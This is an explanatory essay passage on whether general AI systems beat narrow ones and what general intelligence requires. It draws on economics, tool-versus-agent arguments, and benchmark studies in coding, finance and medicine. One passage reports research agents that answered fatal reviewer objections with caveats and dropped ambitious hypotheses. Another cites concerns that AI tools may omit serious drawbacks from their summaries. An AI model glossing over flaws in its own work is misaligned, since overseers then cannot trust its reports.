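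Few studies appear to have tested whether action data improves reasoning on tasks that don't involve a body. The closest positive result is from *Play to Generalize* (2025), in which Yunfei Xie and colleagues took a model that handles images and text and trained it on simple games, including Snake, using reinforcement learning. Its scores on mathematics questions with pictures improved, although the training contained no mathematics. However, the snake is a very simple simulated body. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each move, so the benefit may have come from practising reasoning rather than from acting.

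A better test would train two copies of one model for the same length of time, the first on robot recordings that include the actions and the second on the same videos with the actions removed. If the first copy then did better on written problems about forces, causes and plans, the improvement would have to come from information about action. That copy would still have learned from somebody else's movements, so testing whether a model has to act for itself would take a third copy that controls a robot and chooses what to try.

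## Why developers build general systems rather than narrow ones

Most of the likely reasons for the industry's preference for general models are economic, so the preference doesn't show what general intelligence requires or prove that narrow models can't do the same work. For example, if customers pay more for a model that can read images, developers will train models on images whether or not a general system needs sight.

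### One development cost, many uses

Some invented numbers show how breadth can save money. Suppose a general system costs 1,000 to develop and another 1 to set up for each task, while a narrow system costs 10 and does one task. For n tasks, the general system is cheaper if

1,000 + n < 10n

which is true from 112 tasks upwards. At 111 tasks it costs 1,111, against 1,110 for the narrow systems, and at 112 it costs 1,112 against 1,120. The crossing point depends heavily on the numbers. If a narrow system cost only 3, the general one would need 501 tasks to be cheaper.

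Few customers have 112 tasks, but a developer can spread the 1,000 over many customers who each have a few. This also makes rare tasks worth doing. Suppose a building manager needs to interpret a fault log from an obsolete lift, and everyone in the world with the same problem would together pay 4 for a solution. Nobody will spend 10 to build a narrow system for them, but setting up an existing general system costs only 1.

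The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that it is infeasible to write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy. Even if programmers could do it, some of the tasks would have changed before they finished and new ones would have appeared. Software that could learn new tasks by itself would avoid this problem. The essayist Gwern quotes this passage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

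Developers can also improve performance on many tasks at once by improving one model. With PaLM-E, training data for one kind of task also helped with another. Finance benefited similarly when OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-4, which was not a financial product. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy on questions requiring calculations from financial reports rose from 49% to 69%. A bank with its own narrow system would have had to pay for a similar improvement itself.

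### Jobs that mix many tasks

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed that the field aim for machines that could do paid work. Adams and colleagues quote his claim that real human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people are paid to do. He wanted to reach this goal by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose systems.

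Nilsson called the corresponding test the employment test. His lecture slides give examples including a receptionist, a housekeeping cleaner, a financial examiner and a computer programmer. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, ranks the test as more demanding than one that requires a robot to earn a university degree.

A large enough collection of narrow systems could in principle pass the employment test, but this is difficult because most jobs mix many tasks. A receptionist answers the phone, books rooms, signs for parcels and calms angry visitors, in no predictable order. If software can do everything except calm the visitors, the employer still needs a person at the desk.

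Gwern makes a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process speeds up when part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, then making everything else instantaneous speeds it up by a factor of

1/h

If people account for half the time a process takes, automating the rest can at most double its speed. Reducing their share from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 10 to 20 times the original speed. The last few abilities a system lacks can therefore be worth more than the ones added earlier, which gives developers a reason to keep broadening a system that already does most of a job.

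However, a missing ability doesn't always block automation, because an employer can reorganise the work. For example, one person could deal with angry visitors in ten buildings by video. Reorganising is harder when the tasks depend closely on each other, as when a programmer has to understand a customer's complaint to find the fault in the code.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished between tools and agents. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then shows the result to a person to consider, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, his main example of a tool, suggests a route but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to take the form of tools, which he considered far safer.

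Gwern argues that agents will win this competition, partly because they are what customers want. People use a map to get somewhere, and would rather get there without driving. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the system down, and may eventually make its results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. As the programs improved, the players left more of the moves to them, and by about 2007 human errors were increasingly deciding games.

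He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent, because the system can then choose which examples to learn from, run experiments and practise whatever it does badly. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman only after playing against itself, which took it into positions that the records didn't contain. Recordings of random robot-arm movements might likewise include no successful grasp, so a system that learned only from them would have nothing to imitate. A system that can act can try a movement, see how close it came and try a better one.

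Gwern adds what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also compares only performance, and a tool might still be cheaper to train or do less damage when it is wrong.

Language models only partly fit the argument, because they acquire much of their knowledge in pretraining, without choosing what to read or acting on anything. Acting may still improve them, as Gwern claims.

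The need to act in varied surroundings also pushes developers towards general systems. This doesn't apply to AlphaGo, which acts only on a Go board. A tool that suggests flights can leave the traveller to deal with a rejected card or a cancelled connection. An agent that books the whole trip has to deal with these problems itself, as well as ones its developers never considered.

There is some evidence of demand for both general and specialised systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, asserts that AI companies are building agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The book opposes the development of superhuman AI, so the page is arguing a case but has no commercial reason to exaggerate the technology's appeal. In medicine, the journalist Simon Spichak reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI tools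 at work. Many hospitals are introducing assistants built on general-purpose models. But OpenEvidence, a specialised tool that answers clinical questions, is also popular, with 40% of physicians using it by its maker's unaudited estimate.

### Financial models and programming contests

Even if general systems are cheaper across many tasks, specialised ones might do each task better. A common reply is that general models soon overtake them. The best-known example is BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights that Bloomberg trained on both financial and general text and announced in 2023. Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4 and small models trained for a single task.

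| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of financial news and posts | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Identifying how two named things are related | – | 47 | 56 |
| Answering a series of questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

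The last row gives accuracy in per cent, and the others give F1 scores out of 100. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on everything except finding names. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain this, in which case we can't conclude much from the result about the value of financial training. The small models still won on three of the five tasks, but their performance depended heavily on the text they were trained on. The system that scored 83 at finding names was trained on similar financial agreements, while a version trained on a different kind of text scored 17.

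OpenAI made a more direct comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, its engineers trained the general model o1 further with reinforcement learning on programming. They also designed a procedure that generated thousands of programs with the resulting model, o1-ioi, for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose 50 programs to submit.

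Specialising raised o1's rating on the contest website Codeforces from 1,673 to 1,807 with the extra training, and to 2,214 with the full procedure. But OpenAI's next general model, o3, reached 2,724 without the hand-designed procedure. On the 2024 IOI problems, o3 scored 396 points out of 600, enough for a gold medal, while the specialised o1-ioi had scored 213. During training, o3 had also developed its own checking method, in which it sometimes wrote a slow, simple program and compared its answers with those of the fast program it would submit.

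This looks like the bitter lesson, since a learned method replaced a hand-built one, but o3 was also newer than o1 and trained with much more computing power. The comparison shows that a specialised system can lose its lead to the next general model. Specialising was still useful, because o1-ioi clearly beat the general model it came from.

In 2026 a specialised system did better than any earlier one. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) further trained two of NVIDIA's general models on contest problems. The table gives their average percentage scores with a single attempt at each problem.

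| Model | IOI 2025 | University finals (ICPC) 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small general model, 30 billion weights | 21.7 | 16.9 | 17.6 |
| The same model, specialised | 48.5 | 51.0 | 71.6 |
| Large general model, 550 billion weights | 45.5 | 54.0 | 72.6 |
| The same model, specialised | 50.7 | 57.4 | 74.5 |
| GLM-5.2, a general model from another developer | 66.0 | 65.7 | 83.8 |

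After specialising, the small model performed about as well as a general one 18 times its size, slightly better on one set of problems and slightly worse on the other two. Specialising the large model helped much less, and neither model matched GLM-5.2.

The specialised models also got much of their skill from general ones. They learned from worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, another general model. When Ficek and colleagues used solutions from GLM-5.2 instead, the large model's IOI 2025 score rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's own score.

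They then ran this version during the 2026 IOI, under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. It submitted ten varied solutions to a problem, used the scores to write better ones, and repeated this for up to five rounds. It scored 535.4 points out of 600, compared with 498.3 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 graphics processors. The system combined a specialised model with a search procedure that a general model could also use, so we can't tell from the score how much of the success came from specialising.

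### A dispute about medical models

The evidence from medicine is more contested. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reported a clear win for general models. A later version, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

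EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on questions from the US medical licensing exam, while the clinical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate scored 89.6% and 88.4%. In open-ended medical conversations, the general models scored between 77% and 88%, and the clinical tools scored 61% and 63%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

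Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also ranked first for usefulness, completeness and source quality.

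Both studies have weaknesses. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the design of Vishwanath and colleagues' first version, but accepted that general models may well score highly on standard tests. In the study by Feng and colleagues, OpenEvidence itself collected the data and ran the survey, and 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation.

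The choice of questions may explain much of the disagreement. Feng and colleagues took their questions from OpenEvidence, and they point out that the other study took its physicians' questions from an organisation's version of ChatGPT. Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users, who may have learned what it is good for. The choice of questions can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also came first, by a smaller margin, when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, a test OpenAI developed.

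Neither study simply compares general with narrow intelligence. OpenEvidence is built around a language model and answers questions across dozens of specialties, so it is far broader than Deep Blue. The systems also differ in ways other than breadth. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but warns that this doesn't show that medical training is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, size and design.

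Comparing a model with a specialised version of itself avoids most of this problem. Google made MedGemma by training its general model Gemma 3 further on medical material. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), neither version of MedGemma beat the original Gemma 3 on questions about photographs of wounds. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude scored 62.1%, both higher than all the medical models.

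MedGemma has done better elsewhere. *PsychiatryBench* found that it beat nearly all the general models at assigning cases to specific disorders, but it scored 82% on treatment planning, against 96% for the best of them. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the 27-billion-parameter version answered medical exam questions better than two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. Specialising seems to help most with well-defined tasks that are close to the extra training, and least with tasks that also need broad judgement.

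### Where specialised systems still lead

Some tasks hardly resemble anything a language model does. To predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, biologists use Google DeepMind's AlphaFold and similar systems, not chatbots. Weather forecasting is another such task. In 2023, Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that GraphCast, which learned from about 40 years of weather data, beat a leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of 1,380 measures. It could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

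Forecasting and protein structure prediction both have plenty of data in an unusual format, a clear measure of success and enough demand to pay for a separate system. A general agent doesn't have to match these systems, since it can request a forecast or a protein structure as it would a web search. Developers can therefore have good reasons to build both general and narrow systems.

The first calculation left out running costs, which can make a narrow system the cheaper choice for a heavily used task, even though a general system has the advantage when there are many tasks to cover. In the same invented units, a narrow system costs 9 more than setting up an existing general one. If each use of the narrow system saves 0.001, it recovers the difference after 9,000 uses.

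Models can differ greatly in how much computation they need to run. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the smallest MedGemma needed 500 times less computation than the most demanding model in its comparison. Larger models often did better, but MedGemma beat some much larger general models on medical images. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes an even smaller model, with 0.1 billion weights, that sorts patients' messages by what they are asking for. After training on the hospital's own data, it did better than a general model with 7 billion weights that had received no such training. The difference in training makes the comparison uneven, but that matters little to a hospital that only needs to sort messages.

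In 2025, Belcak and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that small language models could do much of the routine work inside agents, such as putting a request into the right format. They estimated that a model with 7 billion weights costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the requests in three existing agents. These are estimates rather than measured results. Their plan still starts with a large general model. Developers would record what an agent does, find requests that recur, and train small models to handle them.

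Most of the specialised language models in these comparisons also began as general ones. MedGemma was adapted from Gemma 3, and o1-ioi from o1. If adapting a general model is the cheapest way to make a specialist, then even a company that sells only narrow products benefits when someone builds a general model.

### The case for preferring narrow tools

The main argument against following these incentives is that more limited systems are safer. Karnofsky argued that a tool such as Google Maps has no motive to trick its user, because it only scores the options and shows the results. He had in mind a general system that only gives advice, so "tool" here does not mean "narrow". In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed something similar, a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. The same year, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argued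 in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody should combine high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. His proposal would allow powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

Critics reply that a general tool may not stay safe. Gwern notes that people check a system's answers less carefully as they come to trust it, and that a summary can omit a serious drawback. Bostrom suggests that a tool versatile enough to replace an agent might need powerful internal planning processes, which could start to behave like an agent. He thinks it would then be better to design the system as an agent from the start, so that programmers can more easily see what determines its output.

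*LLMs as a planning overhang* also warns that restricting agents and promoting language models that only give advice could backfire. Such tools seem useful and mostly harmless, but the essay argues that people will probably build agents anyway, and those agents could immediately use all the planning ability that had accumulated in the tools. It therefore considers the opposite policy of developing agents sooner, while there is less of that ability for them to use.

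These replies are much weaker against narrow systems. AlphaFold can't plan to acquire more computers, and a program that sorts patients' messages can't hide a drawback in a treatment plan. Such systems are enough for many purposes, and someone who only needs a weather forecast gains nothing from a system that can also write contracts. Narrow systems are less useful for rare tasks and for jobs that mix many tasks, where the economic case for general systems is strongest.

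A company that builds only narrow tools because they are safer will lose customers who want general systems to its rivals. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the commercial pressure to build them to continue. Aguirre calls for governments to enforce limits on the computing power developers can use to train and run their models, rather than relying on companies to resist this pressure.

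## What present systems show about the proposed requirements

Present AI systems provide evidence about what general intelligence requires. The leading language models of late 2026 have no bodies, and their weights normally stay fixed after release. Anything they can do must therefore be possible without a body or further lasting changes to the weights. This argument applies only to what the models can do, and their abilities are very uneven.

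### Scores for ten abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues applied their ten-part definition of AGI to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). They divided each of the ten abilities into narrower ones and split its 10 points among them. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), understanding other minds (2), planning (1) and working out an unstated rule from feedback (1).

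| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points, but 12 of those came from tasks with pictures, video or sound, on which GPT-4 had scored zero. OpenAI had added support for images and audio, so the improvement is poor evidence of what increasing a model's size alone can do.

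Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. The tasks include recalling the name of someone the system met yesterday, retelling a film from last weekend and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Hendrycks and colleagues call this failure perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that can't store new memories has to relearn its context in every interaction.

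A total lets strengths elsewhere hide such a gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore recalculates the scores with averages that punish unevenness, such as the geometric mean. For two scores, this is the square root of their product:

√(50 × 50) = 50, but √(90 × 10) = 30

A single zero brings the geometric mean to zero, however high the other scores are. This builds in the assumption that every ability on the list is indispensable, so a low result can't be evidence for that assumption. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new lasting memories, would also have scored close to zero.

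There seems to be no official score for any model after GPT-5: in August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the points GPT-5 missed and judged that ordinary engineering could supply nearly all of them. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, GPT-5 scored 71%, compared with 44% for a model released 15 months earlier and 89% for people. They thought only memory storage needed a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja, who helped write the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. In a later note on the essay, he said that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

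Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a system is general in Chollet's sense. As Aguilera Briones points out, breadth in the definition behind the score means coverage of many domains, not the ability to cope with new conditions.

### Strong and weak results from 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly a weakness can disappear. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set, which has 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from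 different versions of the tier, but the errors can't explain such a large difference.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long tasks take skilled people, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. By May 2026, METR's figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

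The model still fails half the time on tasks that amount to two days' work, and if b were 1, it would reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to four hours. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the figure partly reflects the limits of the test. The tasks are mostly self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of what people do at work.

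Research is a harder test because nobody can specify in advance what a good answer looks like. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, using the central questions of two unpublished submissions to a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike what it usually handles. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to graphics processors and the open web. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the results.

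The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Apart from one bug in the software around the model, they solved every technical problem without help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had answered a question about this beforehand had expected an endless loop of errors. But the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours and settled for weak negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Neither spent even half of its budget for running the model, so a shortage of money doesn't explain these choices.

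The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents therefore received the information they needed, unlike the delivery robot's planner, which never received the sign. But the reviews listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They answered serious objections by adding caveats instead of changing the experiments.

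The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They have not yet tested more recent models, such as GPT-6 Astra, which might do better.

*PLE* (2026), a test of 85 physical engineering tasks, does include newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47% and 51%, depending on the harness (the software around the model), and GPT-6 Astra scored 48% in the only harness it ran in. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded some of the answers, including its own, so the comparison between the two models may be biased.

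### Do abilities rise together?

If all of a model's abilities depended on one capacity, improving that capacity might eventually fill the remaining gaps. Psychologists have debated a similar idea for a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. A general factor is a single quantity, calculated from the scores, that accounts for much of this shared variation.

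The following scores are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 20 | 30 |
| Older model B | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model C | 70 | 80 |
| Newer model D | 80 | 70 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.92, where 1 would mean that the scores rise in perfect step. Researchers often look for a general factor by calculating the first principal component, which is the weighted total that captures the most variation. For k tests that all have the same positive correlation r with each other, it captures the share

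(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

of the variation in standardised scores. Here that is 1.92 ÷ 2, or 96%. Yet within each generation, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at coding. The strong factor appears only because the newer models are better at both.

Real benchmark scores show a strong factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the first component explained 79%. That study compared the real scores with random ones to decide how many components to keep. The first component explained as much variation as 9.53 average benchmarks, far above the threshold of 1.79 set by the random scores. The second explained as much as 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. But *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities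 Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that up to three components passed this test, although the first still explained almost 70% of the variation.

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. It treats a benchmark score as depending on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models that took different tests. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167. Epoch built the index on the assumption that capability has one main dimension, so the steady rise in scores can't show that there is only one. In 2025, Epoch's Greg Burnham looked for other dimensions in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The main remaining difference between models was that some, notably Anthropic's Claude models, were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

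Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds signs that the general factor may be weakening. On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. The second figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

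Krakauer also explains why a strong factor needn't reflect a single capacity. Newer models do better at almost everything, as in the invented table. Companies train their models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson offered another explanation, in which each test draws on many small abilities and scores correlate because the tests share some of them. For example, a coding problem and a mathematics problem both require reading the question.

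Factor analysis can't reveal much about an ability that every model lacks. If all the models score zero on a memory test, their scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests. A group of models can therefore show a strong general factor even if they all lack an ability that further scaling would never supply.

### Success without a body or changing weights

The argument from present systems is short:

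1. A system can do X.
2. The system doesn't have property P.
3. Therefore P isn't necessary for doing X.

GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of the Tier 4 problems without a body, so solving very hard mathematical problems doesn't require a body. It also learns the rules of new games in ARC-AGI-3 with its weights fixed, so that kind of learning doesn't require changes to the weights. Because an existing system does both, these results count against resource and practical requirements as well as definitional ones.

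Present systems also cast doubt on some confident claims. Qureshi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that next-token predictors struggle with abstraction and goal-directed behaviour because they lack embodiment, an understanding of causes and self-reflection. But some systems can now complete software tasks that take people many hours, which looks like goal-directed behaviour. The newer results don't refute the paper's other claim, that scale alone can't produce AGI, because developers have added tools, reinforcement learning and better context management as well as more computing power.

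Present models have both integration and meta-learning to some degree, so researchers can't use the same argument to test whether either is required. They would have to remove the property from a working system, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they suppressed the J-space in Claude.

If a system without a body fails at a task, that doesn't show the task requires a body, because the failure may have another cause. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the two models, and later models scored far higher, also without bodies. Scores on *PLE* have also risen, from 41% for Claude Opus 5 to 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 with the same software.

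The failures that Kirgis and colleagues describe are similarly hard to attribute to one cause. Human researchers learn what counts as a publishable result over years of feedback, so the agents might have failed because they lacked lasting learning. But better training on examples of good and bad research might also fix the problem, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Are these successes general intelligence?

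A defender of the requirements can accept this whole argument and reply that none of the listed successes is general intelligence. Kriuk calls the result of scaling "broader narrow intelligence". Others classify present systems as an early stage of AGI. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* discusses a scheme that includes tasks such as planning and evaluating one's own work. The scheme's 2025 update rated current systems as "emerging" but not yet "competent" AGI.

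This reply is correct but incomplete. A machine could solve every known mathematics problem and still be unable to learn a new job. However, the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed largely at evaluating their own work, an ability that is plausibly part of general intelligence.

But the reply doesn't by itself show that general intelligence requires a body or lasting memory. Anyone defending a requirement has to name a task that general intelligence includes and explain why a system without the property can't do it. Otherwise they can call any task narrow as soon as a machine succeeds at it. Finding such a task is fairly easy for lasting memory if general intelligence includes long jobs like the new employee's. It is harder for a body, unless the definition counts physical skill.

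### Tools, notes and human records

Another reply is that these systems do have the required property, but something outside the network performs its function. For example, a model with fixed weights can keep notes, and a model without a body can learn from people who have one.

Hendrycks and colleagues call some of these workarounds "capability contortions". One is filling a huge context window with material a person would remember. Another is searching the web for facts the model may have encountered in training but can't recall reliably. They argue that such methods give a brittle illusion of general ability, and that long contexts are too inefficient for work that builds up over days or weeks.

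They may be right that this way of remembering is inefficient, but the system can still remember. None of their memory tasks specifies where the system must store what it has learned. An agent that wrote down yesterday's introductions in a file could probably give the person's name today, so its score would depend on whether the examiner counted the file as part of the system. Khoja and Hiscott say that a dedicated long-term memory is essential, but only that it might "perhaps" take the form of changes to the weights. This reply therefore defends the need for long-term memory but gives up the claim that it must be in the weights.

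Outside help is harder to exclude when testing whether general intelligence requires a body. People who could see and handle things wrote most of the text that language models learn from, built their tools and set their tests. These models show that a machine can do a great deal without a body of its own, but not that the same abilities could have developed if nobody had ever had one. That uncertainty hardly matters to a developer deciding what to build, because the human records already exist. It matters more when a system needs facts that nobody has recorded, such as how a new material behaves.

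### What researchers believe

In a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the results in its 2025 report *Future of AI Research*.

In an earlier survey about a narrower goal, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether larger versions of existing techniques could practically solve any important problem in their field, given the data and computing power that might exist this century. The survey had 480 respondents. Only 17% of the active researchers it targeted agreed, though they had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree.

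Neither question covered what else might be necessary. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom came closer in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, when they asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Of the 170 people who replied, who could choose more than one approach, 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures, 40% artificial neural networks and 35% embodied systems. Müller and Bostrom had invited 549 people, some from groups with a particular interest in AGI, so the sample may not represent the field.

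These answers are weak evidence about what general intelligence requires. All three surveys predate the results from 2026, and respondents could reject scaling over concerns about memory, embodiment, energy costs or a shortage of data. The AAAI's wording is also ambiguous, because respondents might disagree about whether a model with tools and a notes file is a current approach scaled up or a new architecture.
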